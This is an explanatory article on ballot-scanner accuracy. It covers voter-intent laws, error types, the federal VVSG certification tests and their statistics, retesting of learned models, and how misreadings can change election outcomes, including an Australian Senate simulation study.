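# Machine reading of ballots: acceptable error rates and confidence thresholds for human review

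## How does a machine read a ballot, and what counts as a misreading?

Most American voters mark their choices on paper, and machines do most of the counting. A scanner takes a picture of each sheet, and a program uses it to work out which candidates the voter chose. Barretto, Chown and colleagues noted in *Improving the Accuracy of Ballot Scanners Using Supervised Learning* (2021) that about 70% of registered voters live in places that use hand-marked paper ballots. The method works well when voters fill in the ovals as instructed, but other marks, such as faint ticks and ovals filled in and then crossed out, cause problems.

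In November 2008 Minnesota recounted a Senate race between the Republican Norm Coleman and the Democrat Al Franken. The campaigns could challenge any ballot, and MPR News showed readers some of the challenged ones in *What we're dealing with here* (2008). On one, the ink missed the ovals but was closest to Franken's. The voter may have meant to vote for Franken, or may have been scribbling to restart a stalled pen. A machine can count a mark like that as a vote, ignore it, or pass the ballot to a person. Counting or ignoring the mark is a guess and can be wrong. Passing the ballot to a person takes up that person's time, and it only helps if they can tell what the voter meant.

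Such ballots are rare. MPR News' *Minnesota recount* (2008) reports that on one day of the recount officials went through 452,249 ballots and the campaigns challenged 221 of them, about 1 in 2,000. They still mattered in that race because it was so close. The first tally put Coleman 215 votes ahead, and Franken won by 312 out of 2.9 million, according to Lopresti, Nagy and Barney Smith in *Document Analysis Issues in Reading Optical Scan Ballots*.

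### Kinds of ballot

A voting target is the place on a ballot where a voter marks one choice. It is usually an oval, but some ballots use squares or an arrow with a gap to close. Ranked-choice ballots, which Alaska and Maine use, give each candidate a row of targets, one for first choice, one for second and so on. On all of these ballots, the machine has to determine whether each target contains a vote.

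Other voters use a touchscreen. In Georgia, the device prints a sheet with a QR code (a square barcode) and a summary in ordinary text, and scanners count from the code. AJC, the Atlanta newspaper, reported in *Georgia lawmakers punt fight over voting machines to 2028* (2026) that critics object because voters cannot check a barcode by looking at it. State law is due to make the text the official vote instead, but legislators have delayed the change. Dukes (2026), in *Georgia election bill deadlines*, gave January 2028 as the new date for removing the codes. To count from text, a scanner has to recognise letters, while a QR code has built-in error correction that lets a scanner read it correctly despite slight damage. A badly damaged code will usually fail to decode, which is much better than decoding into the wrong name.

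Handwriting is even harder for a machine to read. American ballots have blank lines for write-in candidates, Australian voters number the candidates, and Japanese voters write out their chosen candidate's name. To read these ballots, the machine has to tell a 1 from a 7, or one surname from another, as well as detect ink.

### From paper to tally

Systems that read oval ballots follow much the same steps. *Ballot Interpretation* describes in unusual detail the steps used by VotingWorks, a non-profit maker of voting equipment. The scanner captures both sides of the sheet in greyscale. The program crops each image and turns every pixel black or white, setting the brightness cutoff separately for each image so that tinted paper is not read as ink. It then checks for unbroken black columns, which usually mean dirt in the scanner, and stops if it finds one.

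The program next aligns the ballot using timing marks, the small black bars that run around its edge. It finds the bars at the four corners, then the rest along the lines between them, and stops if it cannot find the corners. It also measures the spacing of the bars, because a ballot printed at reduced scale would have every oval in the wrong place. Hand-marked ballots from VotingWorks also carry a QR code, which holds no votes but identifies the precinct and ballot style. The code's position shows which way up the sheet is, and the election's data files list the location of every oval on that ballot style.

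The program then reads the votes. It compares each oval with a picture of an empty one and computes a match score, which measures how well it has located the oval, and a mark score, which measures how much of the oval the voter's ink covers. An empty oval typically has a mark score below 1%. The program compares the mark score with a darkness threshold, decides which ovals hold votes, and writes the result to a cast vote record, which stores how the machine read that ballot. Adding up the records gives the tally.

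A mistake in an early step carries through to the later ones. Barretto and colleagues worked with ballots from Humboldt County, California, that had no timing marks, so they aligned each scan by the corners of a printed border. This corrected for sheets that had shifted but not for sheets that had warped in the feeder, and badly centred ovals caused most of their program's mistakes. Bajcsy, Li-Baboud and Brady (2015), who also used Humboldt scans, report in *Systematic Measurement of Marginal Mark Types on Voting Ballots* that one faulty image, such as a partial scan, degraded the alignment of every ballot after it. They had to remove about 3 such images out of 1,600 by eye. Faint pencil marks can also vanish when a scanner stores only black and white, and no later step can recover them.

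Most ovals are easy to read. In the Barretto and colleagues sample of 149,394 Humboldt targets, roughly 69% were empty and 29% were properly filled. The rest included 1,903 light marks, 1,115 X's, 489 partly filled ovals, 316 that the voter had filled and crossed out, and 93 check marks. Engineers call these marginal marks. NIST, the US standards institute, has explained that "marginal" refers to the limit of what a scanner can detect, not the margin of the page. Marginal marks made up 8.5% of all the marks in the sample, a far larger share than the small fraction of ballots challenged in Minnesota. The two figures measure different things in different places, but much of the gap must come from marks that are hard for a scanner to read but obvious to a person.

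### Voter intent as the reference

A machine misreads a ballot when its reading differs from what the law counts as a vote. *Voting systems standards*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires each state to define what counts as a vote on each kind of voting system it uses. According to the Movement Advancement Project's *Voter Intent Laws*, 48 states had a law or rule as of June 2026 on how officials should work out what a voter meant.

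States' definitions of a valid vote differ a good deal. Minnesota's statute *Determining Voter's Intent* allows a mark outside its proper place to count if it is near enough to a name to show the voter's intent clearly. Michigan Election Law's *Counting and recounting of votes* requires a mark inside the predefined area if the voting system has one. If officials took the ink near Franken's oval for a vote, a scanner that ignored it would have misread the ballot under Minnesota's rule but not under Michigan's.

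Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Determination of Voter Intent for Colorado Elections* (2017), marks outside the targets count if the voter marked the whole ballot that way. If some marks fall inside the targets and some outside, only those inside count. Whether a mark is a vote can depend on marks elsewhere on the sheet. Michigan officials must also compare a suspected stray mark with the voter's other marks. A program that scores one oval at a time lacks this evidence, no matter how clear its image of the oval is.

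Sometimes the rule itself is unclear. *Counting by the Book* (2026), a study of Alaska's ranked-choice elections, observes that Maine's ranked-choice statute refers to an overvote (more marks than the voter may make) at the highest ranking still in play, while the state's regulations throw out every ranking at or below an overvote. The two could treat the same ballot differently, and better scanning would not settle which result is correct. State rules also vary enough in specificity that Kopko (2021), in *"X" Marks the Spot, Or Does It?*, devised a scheme to classify all of them by it. Even a detailed manual can't cover every case, and the Washington Secretary of State's *Statewide Standards on What Is a Vote* (2014) refers unforeseen ones to the county canvassing board.

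Researchers who build or test ballot readers need correct answers to compare against, which they get by asking people to label marks. Bajcsy and colleagues had ten people sort 461 doubtful marks into types such as cross, check mark and lightly filled. They then discarded ties, marks with less than 87.5% agreement, and marks that most people considered ordinary filled ones, which left 168.

Those people were judging what a mark looked like, though, not whom the voter wanted. Barretto and colleagues merged their classes for light, partial and proper marks because their labellers disagreed about the boundaries, but they report that the vote was clear in every such case. Their totals matched the county's official results or came within 1 or 2 votes in most contests. The largest gap was 15 votes in 6,529, and most of the discrepancies came from malformed or flipped scans that they had not labelled.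 So the reference seems fairly reliable for ordinary ballots, but it is less reliable for those that campaigns dispute. Lopresti and colleagues, who set out to label the 6,737 challenged ballots from Minnesota, designed their labelling system to hold several conflicting interpretations of one mark because they thought the idea of a single correct answer suited ballots poorly.

### Kinds of error and their units

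A false vote is one that the machine counts but the law does not. For example, if a voter fills in an oval, crosses it out and marks nobody else, Colorado election judges would record no vote in that contest. But the Colorado Secretary of State acknowledges that the judges would learn of the correction only in a hand count, or if the scanner had sent them the ballot for some unrelated reason. A missed vote is a lawful choice, perhaps marked with a thin X, that the machine does not record.

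The third error is the false overvote, in which the machine finds more marks than the contest allows even though the voter's choice is clear under the law. A voter may rest the pen in one oval before filling in another, or mark a printed candidate and then write the same name on the write-in line and mark that too. Colorado judges count one valid vote in either case, but a machine that treated the contest as overvoted would count none.

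A single misread target can help or hurt a candidate, depending on the other marks in the contest. If the machine reads a resting-pen mark as a vote in an otherwise blank contest, a candidate gains a vote that nobody cast. The candidate the voter chose loses a vote if the machine makes the same mistake beside a properly filled oval.

A voter's own mistake is not a misreading. If someone fills in the wrong oval by accident, a machine that counts that vote has read the ballot correctly. The federal error rate likewise excludes errors "attributable to an act of the voter". Faint or misplaced marks are harder to classify, because they break the instructions but many states require officials to count them as votes.

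Any of these errors can have a rate per target, per contest or per ballot, and the figures differ so much that a rate without its unit means nothing. Suppose a machine misreads each target with probability p, independently of the others. It reads one target correctly with probability 1 − p, and all n targets on a ballot with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the ballot contains at least one misreading is therefore

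1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1 in 10,000 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 0.00995, so an error rate of one in ten thousand targets produces an error on roughly one ballot in a hundred. A hundred targets is a realistic number. Barretto and colleagues' second sample, from Pueblo County, Colorado, averaged about 86 per ballot, while their Humboldt pages averaged about 6. They put the upper bound for a traditional ballot at around 128 targets per page.

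| What the rate refers to | Targets | Chance of at least one misreading if p = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Contest with five choices | 5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Average Humboldt page | 6 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Average Pueblo ballot | 86 | 1 in 117 |
| Two-sided ballot with 128 targets per page | 256 | 1 in 40 |

If each ballot has 100 targets, keeping misread ballots to 1 in 10,000 requires the machine to misread no more than about 1 target in a million.

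Real misreadings are not independent. A voter who makes thin X's tends to make them all the way down the sheet, and a crooked scan displaces every oval. Such clustering changes how many ballots contain an error, but the average number of misread targets per ballot is still n × p. With the same p, 10,000 ballots of 100 targets each will have 100 misread targets on average. These affect nearly 100 ballots if they are scattered at random, but only 10 if they occur ten to a ballot. The formula therefore gives close to a worst case for the number of ballots with an error, but it understates how many errors each of those ballots contains.

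Including blank targets can also make an error rate misleading, because most targets on most ballots are empty and very easy to read. A machine that ignored every light mark in the Humboldt sample but read everything else correctly would misread 1.3% of all targets, or about 4% of the marks voters made.

### Rejection

A machine can send a ballot, or one contest on it, to officials instead of interpreting it itself. This is called rejection, and the officials' interpretation is called adjudication. Sometimes the machine rejects the whole sheet, for example when the program cannot find the timing marks, but more often the problem is one mark in one contest. In Colorado, a bipartisan team of election judges then takes over. In counties with the right software, the judges work from an image on a screen. Elsewhere, they examine the paper ballot and, if necessary, copy the voter's choices onto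 a new ballot.

A scanner's rejection of a ballot does not determine whether the vote is valid. Election officials decide that later, and election law uses "reject" to mean refusing to count a ballot. Minnesota's intent statute, for example, forbids officials to reject a ballot over a technical error if they can still determine the voter's intent. Under Minnesota Statutes' *Defective Ballots* (2024), election judges who cannot determine the voter's intent write "Defective" on the back of the ballot, or "Defective as to" a particular office if the rest of the ballot is sound.

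Human review creates work, which multiplies in the same way as the errors. One doubtful target is enough to send a whole contest to officials. If 1 target in 1,000 is doubtful, and doubtful targets occur independently, then about 9.5% of ballots with a hundred targets (1 − 0.999^100) will contain at least one, and somebody will have to look at them.

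## What error rate do election rules allow?

American testing laboratories check ballot scanners against a federal standard, the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG). The version behind most certified equipment sets a target of no more than one error in 10 million ballot positions (the places where a voter can make a mark) and allows up to one in 500,000 in testing. At the target rate, a county whose ballots have 100 positions each would have, on average, one misread position in every 100,000 ballots. The newest version drops both rates and requires a voting system to read 10 million positions without error.

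### Where the limits come from

Section 301(a)(5) of the Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires voting systems used in federal elections to meet the error rate in section 3.2.1 of the standards that the Federal Election Commission had issued earlier that year. Those standards contain both the target of 1 in 10 million and the test limit of 1 in 500,000. Congress specified the version in force when the Act passed, so later revisions do not change the legal limit.

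The Act also created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which took over the standards and renamed them guidelines. The EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines* (2005), usually called VVSG 1.0, kept both figures. The EAC adopted VVSG 2.0 in February 2021. According to the EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025), following the guidelines is voluntary except where state law requires it. The stricter 2021 test therefore binds only the states that have chosen it, while the 2002 error rate binds every state in federal elections.

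The EAC gave little reason for either number. In an appendix to VVSG 1.0, it wrote that a rate of 1 in 500,000 was more than good enough to identify the right winner "in almost every election", but it showed no calculation. The appendix is also inconsistent about units, referring to ballot positions in one place, characters in another and votes in a third. But it clearly includes blanks, so an empty oval that a scanner reads as empty counts as a correct reading.

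### The test in VVSG 1.0

Measuring an error rate as low as 1 in 10 million would take an enormous number of ballots, because a lab would need to see several errors to estimate how often they happen. VVSG 1.0 avoids this by using a sequential test, a method named after the statistician Abraham Wald. The lab does not try to measure the rate. It keeps feeding ballots until the results clearly favour one of two hypotheses:

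- the machine is good, with an error rate p₀ of 1 in 10,000,000
- the machine is bad, with an error rate p₁ of 1 in 500,000

The EAC set a 5% limit on the risk of failing a good machine in testing and the same limit on the risk of passing a bad one.

Suppose the machine has read n positions correctly in a row. A good machine is somewhat more likely to do this than a bad one, by a factor of

((1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁))^n

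Under Wald's rule, the lab accepts the machine once this factor reaches 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. For very small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so taking logarithms gives

n = ln 19 / (p₁ − p₀) = 2.94444 / 0.0000019 ≈ 1,549,705

Without the approximation the answer is 1,549,703, which is the number of error-free positions the appendix to VVSG 1.0 requires.

A bad machine is 20 times as likely as a good one to misread any given position, so one error divides the factor by 20. If the error comes before the machine has read 26,997 positions correctly, the factor drops below 1/19 and the machine fails. If it comes later, the lab continues the test, and the machine needs another ln 20 / (p₁ − p₀), or 1,576,701, correct readings to make up for the error. This brings the total to 3,126,404.

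A machine that passes therefore probably misreads fewer than 1 position in 500,000, but its error rate may still be well above the target. A machine that misreads 1 position in a million, ten times the target rate, has about a 21% chance of reading the first 1,549,703 positions without an error.

### The test in VVSG 2.0

Under Requirement 1.2-C of the EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines VVSG 2.0* (2021), a voting system must read and tabulate at least 10 million ballot positions accurately. The EAC took the number from the old target but changed its meaning. It is now the size of the test, and the system fails if it makes any error.

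This is easy to mistake for proof that the machine meets the old target. As with the targets on a single ballot, a machine with error rate p reads n positions without error with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect run is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3 / n

Under the statistical rule of three, if a machine reads n ballot positions without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. For 10 million positions, that limit is 3 in 10 million, or about 1 in 3.3 million. Demonstrating the old target of 1 in 10 million with the same confidence would take 30 million positions without an error.

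The test is very demanding for manufacturers, though. A machine exactly at the old target would average one error in 10 million positions and have about a 37% chance of making none.

| True error rate | Chance of no error in 1,549,703 positions (VVSG 1.0, first stage) | Chance of no error in 10,000,000 positions (VVSG 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500,000 | 4.5% | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 21% | 1 in 22,000 |
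| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 98% | 90% |
| 1 in 195 million | 99% | 95% |

The chances of passing under VVSG 1.0 are a little higher than the middle column shows, because that test allows a machine to recover from an error. To have a 95% chance of passing the new test, a machine needs an error rate of about 1 in 195 million, roughly a twentieth of the old target.

The EAC also allows no errors if a lab tests more than 10 million positions. A larger test would give better evidence, but a machine with the old target error rate would pass a test of 20 million positions only 14% of the time, so manufacturers have an incentive to stop at the minimum. Repeat attempts would also weaken the test. A machine with an error rate of 3 in 10 million has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 14% chance of passing at least once if a lab lets it try three times unchanged.

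A voting system usually includes several devices, such as a small scanner for polling places and a fast one for postal ballots. The EAC (2023) decided in a formal interpretation of 1.2-C that the total of 10 million positions applies to the system as a whole, with no minimum for any one device. The test lab proposes how to divide the positions among the devices, and the EAC approves the division as part of the test plan. Positions that a ballot-marking device reads count only if some device in the system also tabulates them.

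The EAC described 1.2-C as more stringent than the old rule, which is true for the system as a whole, but it could be weaker for a single device. If a lab assigned a tenth of the positions to one scanner, reading all 1 million without error would show only that the scanner's error rate was no higher than 3 in a million. The old limit was 2 in a million, and VVSG 1.0 applied the sample of about 1.55 million to each device and processing function separately. A careful lab would presumably give the main scanners a much larger share, but 1.2-C does not require this.

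### Which marks the lab uses

All of these calculations assume that each position is an independent trial. But a lab is unlikely to find 10 million different marks, and it can reach that total much more easily by scanning the same ballots repeatedly.

If a lab runs a deck with 1,000 different marks through a scanner 10,000 times, it reads 10 million marks. The repeats help find random errors, such as those caused by a crooked feed or a speck of dust on the lens. They provide very little information about errors that depend on a mark's appearance, because a program that reads a thin X correctly once will probably read it correctly again. For those errors, the sample size is closer to 1,000 than to 10 million, and the rule of three gives a bound of 3 in 1,000. The EAC acknowledged something like this in the appendix to VVSG 1.0, where it wrote that its tests were mainly concerned with random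 errors but could also detect bias.

The kinds of marks in a test deck matter at least as much as their number. A machine that ignores every light mark could easily pass the VVSG 2.0 test if the deck contained only dark, neatly filled ovals. An error bound of 3 in 10 million applies only to ballots marked like the ones in the deck.

The EAC's *VVSG 2.0 Implementation Working Group Agenda* (2020) contains a draft requirement, 1.2-D "Mark quality", under which test marks would have varied as they do in typical elections. The lab would have prepared ballots to match, and a scanner could have flagged borderline marks for adjudication. The February 2021 version of VVSG 2.0 dropped this requirement and reused the number 1.2-D for one about handling the maximum volume of ballots. Its requirements on marks, 1.2-A and 1.2-B, cover how accurately the system recognises marks according to the manufacturer's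 specifications and whether it can tell votes from marginal marks, but they no longer require the lab to imitate real voters' marks.

Because the test defines errors by "manufacturer specifications", what counts as an error in the lab can also differ from what counts as one under the law. If the specification is to ignore ink outside the oval, a scanner that does so has made no error in the lab, even where that ink is a valid vote under state law.

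*VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Voting System Test Report* (Bickley, 2026) describes how SLI Compliance, a test lab in Colorado, examined the system between December 2024 and June 2026. The lab ran 22 test cases on accuracy and a separate 10 on marginal marks, smudges, folds and perforations. In the second set, the system could either read a mark correctly or send it for adjudication. Referring doubtful marks to a person is therefore acceptable, and 1.2-C sets no limit on how many a system may refer. A manufacturer whose system had trouble reading faint marks could have it refer all of them, leaving election offices to do the extra work.

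By the rule of three, academic test sets are also too small to establish very low error rates. If a program read all 149,394 targets in the Humboldt sample correctly, that would show only that its error rate was probably below 1 in 50,000, which is ten times the old test limit. Researchers usually test on only part of their data, so they can show even less.

### Which systems have passed

It took more than four years for a system to meet the new standard, VVSG 2.0. The EAC (2025) announced the first certification in July 2025, for Verity Vanguard 1.0 from Hart InterCivic, a Texas manufacturer. In January 2026 the EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026) listed 88 systems, many of them old versions of the same product. The EAC had certified 81 under VVSG 1.0, five under the 2002 standards, and only two under VVSG 2.0, Verity Vanguard 1.0 and Smartmatic's VSR1 2.1. The EAC (2026) certified an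 updated Vanguard, version 1.1, in June 2026.

VotingWorks may be the next manufacturer to have a system certified. The EAC accepted SLI Compliance's findings, a step towards certification, in its *Approval of VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Test Report* (2026), dated August 27. The EAC's *Voting Systems Under Test* (2026) now lists VxSuite 4.1 but not 4.0, which suggests that 4.0 has finished the process. Six other systems on that list are seeking certification under VVSG 2.0, three of them from Election Systems & Software (ES&S), a large American manufacturer.

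Most American ballots almost certainly still go through machines that passed the older test. ES&S's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) confirms that the company's systems now in use are certified to VVSG 1.0. Since November 2023, the EAC has let manufacturers modify such systems only to update security, fix bugs, replace off-the-shelf parts that have reached the end of their life, adapt to changes in a jurisdiction's rules, or add components that comply with VVSG 2.0. A company that wanted to put a learned model into an existing scanner would have to justify the change on one of these grounds, most plausibly the last.

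### Retesting after a change

Manufacturers often change certified systems, and most changes have nothing to do with reading marks. In June 2026, for example, the EAC approved a new power cord for one ES&S device. A change like that doesn't justify having a lab scan 10 million positions again.

Under VVSG 1.0, if a manufacturer changed only the software, the system needed software tests and tests of the whole system but did not have to repeat the hardware tests. The EAC's 2023 interpretation covers changes to systems certified under VVSG 2.0. A modified system must still meet the requirement of 10 million positions, and the lab decides whether the change warrants accuracy testing and how to distribute the positions. The interpretation does not mention learned models.

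A retrained model seems to be a clear case for repeating the whole test. When a manufacturer moves the darkness threshold of a conventional scanner, the change affects only marks that score between the old and new thresholds, so the lab can concentrate on those. Retraining adjusts the numerical weights that the model uses for every mark. It may fix the thin X's but break something that worked before, such as reading ovals filled in with red ink. A perfect run by the old model is therefore weak evidence about the new one. Reading the source code won't help much either, since the weights can change while the code stays the same.

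Ten million positions is about 116,000 ballots if each has 86 targets, as in Pueblo County. A lab could use fewer sheets by choosing ballots with more targets, or run the new model on stored images from the earlier test. Stored images would reveal new mistakes in interpretation with little work, but 1.2-C requires the voting system itself to read the positions, and it's unclear whether the EAC would accept images in place of paper. The images would also become less useful each time the manufacturer corrected the model after seeing its errors on them.

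Under these rules a manufacturer would probably freeze a model after training and retrain it only when preparing a new version for certification. This process would exclude a model that kept learning from ballots during an election, because the model counting the votes would differ from the one the lab tested.

A learned model also makes it harder to meet Requirement 1.2-B, which calls for the manufacturer to specify which marks the system detects and to state the degree of uncertainty. For a conventional scanner, the specification can be a darkness threshold and a margin around it. A learned model's rule consists of its weights, which no tester can use as a description of a valid mark. The manufacturer would have to write a specification in ordinary terms, perhaps with pictures of valid and invalid marks, and then show that the model follows it.

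### Accuracy rules outside the United States

The Philippines uses a far looser numerical limit. For the 2010 election, its Commission on Elections required counting machines to read marks with at least 99.995% accuracy, or no more than one error in 20,000 marks. In the acceptance test, the commission's testers used 20,000 valid marks and allowed one error, according to the Philippine Supreme Court's decision in *Roque v. Comelec* (2009).

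That limit covers only marks, while the American one also covers blank targets. If ballots had the Humboldt mix of marked and blank targets, and a machine read every blank one correctly, one error in 20,000 marks would be about one in 64,000 targets, still roughly 150 times the American target error rate. The test is also too small to enforce the limit. A machine with twice the permitted error rate would average two errors in 20,000 marks, but would make one or none, and so pass, about 41% of the time.

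The Council of Europe's 2017 recommendation on electronic voting, CM/Rec(2017)5, covers the electronic counting of paper ballots as well as voting by computer, but sets no maximum error rate. Instead, it recommends that there be sound evidence that each authentic vote is accurately included in the result, and that people be able to verify this evidence by means independent of the voting system. It also recommends that an independent body evaluate a system before its introduction, at intervals afterwards, and after any significant change, which would surely include retraining a model. The recommendation is not binding, and without a number each country has to decide for itself how many errors are too many. However, its provision for independent evidence applies to the real election, whereas a certification test examines only a lab's test ballots.

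### Laws on AI in vote counting

The American accuracy requirements apply to a learned reader as they do to any other. A few legislators have tried to impose stricter rules. In 2023 the Arizona legislature passed Senate Bill 1565, which would have banned artificial intelligence and learning software from machines that process ballots. Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it, saying it dealt with problems the state did not have. Such a ban would have made it unnecessary to decide how accurate a learned reader needs to be. But it would have been unclear whether the ban covered a model that a manufacturer trains once and then freezes, since that model is no longer learning when it processes real ballots.

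The European Union's AI Act (2024) places special duties on "high-risk" systems, which under Annex III include AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or the way people vote. A program that misreads ballots can affect an outcome, but it is intended to record votes, not to influence them. On the most natural reading, the Annex III entry is aimed at persuasion and does not cover vote counting.

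A court or regulator might read it more broadly, since a counting program's output helps determine who wins. The developer would then have to declare the system's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy, so even a country that treated ballot readers as high-risk would need to find its error limit elsewhere.

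## How many misreadings can change who wins?

Another way to judge a count is to compare its errors with the winner's lead. The number of errors an election can tolerate then depends on the size of the lead and on which candidate the errors hurt. In 2026 Mike Visconti, a Republican, led a race for the New Hampshire House by 1,358 votes to 1,355. A recount gave the seat to his Democratic opponent by 1,358 to 1,357, according to the Concord Monitor's *After a recount, NH House seat decided by a single vote* (2026). The newspaper does not report what caused the changes, but a net shift of four votes was enough to change the winner.

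### Lost votes and the lead

Suppose N people vote in a contest between A and B, whose true shares of the vote are a and b. The machine misses a fraction eA of A's votes and eB of B's. It then reports that A leads by

N[a(1 − eA) − b(1 − eB)]

If candidates A and B receive shares a and b of N votes, A's true lead is N(a − b). When the machine loses their votes at rates eA and eB, that lead shrinks by N(a·eA − b·eB). If both rates equal e, the reported lead is N(a − b)(1 − e), which is slightly too small but still has the right candidate in front. In a close race, a and b are both about one half, so the lead shrinks by roughly N(eA − eB)/2. Whether the errors change the winner therefore depends on the difference between the two loss rates, and hardly at all on how high they are.

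In a hypothetical election with a million votes, A beats B by 500,100 to 499,900, a lead of 200. The machine misses 350 votes. If it misses them at random, each is about equally likely to have been for A or B, so the lead changes by the sum of 350 steps of plus or minus one. That sum averages almost zero and has a standard deviation of √350, or about 19 votes. A change large enough to erase the lead would be more than ten standard deviations, which practically never happens. But if all 350 missed votes were for A, the machine's count would show B winning by 150.

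The missed votes can change the winner even if they weren't all for A. She loses the election if at least 276 of the 350 missed votes, or 79%, were hers.

Random errors have to be far more numerous than one-sided errors to change the winner. If A leads by 200 votes and every lost vote is hers, 201 losses are enough to defeat her. If the losses are random, it takes about 15,000 to give B even a 5% chance of winning. Doubling the lead doubles the number of one-sided losses needed but quadruples the number of random ones.

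A false overvote, such as one caused by a pen resting in B's oval, has the same effect as a missed vote, because A loses a valid vote and B gains nothing. In the invented election, 300 false overvotes among A's supporters and 99 among B's would make B the winner by one vote. A more sensitive scanner will pick up more stray marks as well as more faint votes, so a manufacturer can't avoid the problem by increasing sensitivity.

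| What the voter chose | What the machine recorded | Change in A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| A | No vote | −1 |
| A | Overvote | −1 |
| Nobody | B | −1 |
| A third candidate | B | −1 |
| A | B | −2 |
| B | No vote or overvote | +1 |

*Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (2009) explains that one wrongly recorded vote can shift the lead by at most two votes. In a simple contest where voters fill in ovals, a scanner must misread two ovals to turn a vote for A into a vote for B, missing the mark for A and detecting one for B that isn't there. A badly aligned scan could cause both errors at once.

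A misreading affects the margin differently if a proposal needs more than a simple majority. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes a case in which reading a "no" as a "yes" overstates the margin by one vote, and reading a "no" as invalid overstates it by two-thirds of a vote. These figures fit a measure that needs two-thirds of the valid votes. Under that rule, reading a "yes" as invalid reduces the margin by a third of a vote, half the effect of reading a "no" as invalid.

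### Whether errors cancel out

Votes lost to a common cause often come from similar voters. Schneier (2006), in *The Inherent Inaccuracy of Voting*, pointed out that even one failed voting machine will hurt one candidate more than another, depending on where the machine is. Marking habits can have the same effect. During Wisconsin's 2016 presidential recount, officials in the city of Marinette found hundreds of absentee ballots marked in ways a scanner would likely have trouble reading, such as in red ink or with incomplete arrows. If absentee voters in a city like that favour A by 60 to 40, every 100 lost votes shrinks her lead by 20. A little over a thousand lost votes would erase her lead of 200 in the invented election.

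*Learning from Recounts*, by Ansolabehere, Burden and colleagues, examines that recount and an earlier one in Wisconsin. It distinguishes net error, in which mistakes in opposite directions cancel, from absolute error, in which they add up. By the absolute measure, the first count in 2016 got at least 0.59% of ballots wrong, or roughly 17,500. Yet Donald Trump's lead over Hillary Clinton grew by only 131 votes, from 22,617 to 22,748, according to the Wisconsin Elections Commission (2016).

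Many of the errors did not involve either leading candidate. Without write-in votes, the absolute error rate falls to 0.17%. Ansolabehere and colleagues also attribute most of the differences to administrative mistakes, such as copying down a wrong total, so 0.59% is not a rate of machine misreading. But their distinction applies to misreadings too, since they note that a count could in principle get every ballot wrong and still produce the correct totals.

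A recount can confirm the winner without showing that the machines read the ballots accurately. In December 2026 a hand recount of about 325,000 ballots in Minnesota's 1st congressional district cut the Democrat's lead from 324 votes to 317, according to unofficial totals in The Rio Times' *Minnesota Recount Flips a US House Seat* (2026). The change of seven could have come from seven errors or from a few hundred that mostly cancelled each other out.

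Recounts rarely shift many votes. FairVote's *An analysis of statewide election recounts, 2000-2023* found 36 statewide recounts in 6,929 elections, with an average shift of 551 votes, or 0.03%. Only three reversed the result, and in each the initial lead was no more than 0.06%. In one of them, Washington's 2004 race for governor, a Republican lead of 261 votes became a Democratic lead of 129. Hand recounts moved the totals more than machine recounts, presumably because people judged voters' intent differently from the machines.

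### Random errors in the Australian Senate

In the invented election, random errors were assumed to affect both candidates equally. Blom, Conway and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption on real votes in *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* and found an election where it did not hold.

Australians elect senators by the single transferable vote, a system for filling several seats at once. Voters rank the candidates. A candidate who reaches a quota of votes wins a seat, and any surplus passes to those voters' next choices at a reduced weight. If nobody has reached the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out and that candidate's ballots move to the next choice. Counting continues until all the seats are full.

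Voters can number parties, in boxes above a line on the ballot, or individual candidates, in boxes below it. For a ballot to be valid, the number 1 must appear exactly once above the line, or each number from 1 to 6 must appear exactly once below it. If a later number is missing or repeated, the ballot still counts, but only for the preferences before that number.

The researchers used the preferences that the Australian Electoral Commission published for all eight states and territories in 2016 and 2019. Officials had produced these from scans, using both software and human data entry. Since nobody outside the commission could compare them with the paper, the team treated the published data as correct and added errors in three ways:

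- at each preference, cut off the rest of the list with probability ε
- replace each digit, with probability ε, by a digit drawn at random from 0 to 9
- change each digit according to a table of how often a digit-reading program confused it with each of the others; the program took a 4 for a 9, for example, 0.72% of the time

After adding errors, they reapplied the validity rules and recounted the ballots. They ran 1,000 simulated counts for each election at each setting of the first two models.

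At error rates up to 1%, the winners changed in only one of the 16 elections, Tasmania in 2016. In the real count there, Nick McKim of the Greens beat Kate McCulloch of One Nation to the twelfth and last seat by just 141 votes, fewer than the 285 votes lost to rounding.

As the error rate rose, the seat moved steadily from McKim to McCulloch, rather than switching between them at random. McKim won every time with no errors, the result reversed at about 0.5% per digit, and McCulloch won consistently at 1%. With the confusion table, which has an average error rate of 0.89% per digit, McCulloch won 99.5% of the 1,000 simulations.

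This happened because the two candidates' supporters filled in their ballots differently. About 30% of the voters who preferred McKim to McCulloch voted below the line, compared with 19% of those who preferred McCulloch. A misread digit was much more likely to invalidate a below-the-line ballot because six numbers had to be right instead of one.

In a rough calculation where a machine misreads 1% of digits, an above-the-line ballot has about a 1% chance of losing its only essential number. A below-the-line ballot has a 1 − 0.99^6, or 5.9%, chance of losing at least one of its six. Averaged over each candidate's supporters, that is a loss of about 2.5% of the ballots favouring McKim and 1.9% of those favouring McCulloch. eA and eB therefore differ even though every digit is equally likely to be misread.

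Blom and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the validity rule. When a below-the-line ballot needed only a clear first preference, as an above-the-line ballot does, McKim kept the seat in most simulations even with errors. When the rule required more than six correct numbers, he lost it at lower error rates.

Misreadings also removed later preferences from ballots that stayed valid. At a 1% error rate, ballots with around 60 usable preferences kept only about 30 on average, while those with 10 kept nearly all of them. This should have helped McKim, because McCulloch relied more on later preferences, but the effect was too small to make up for the McKim ballots that became invalid.

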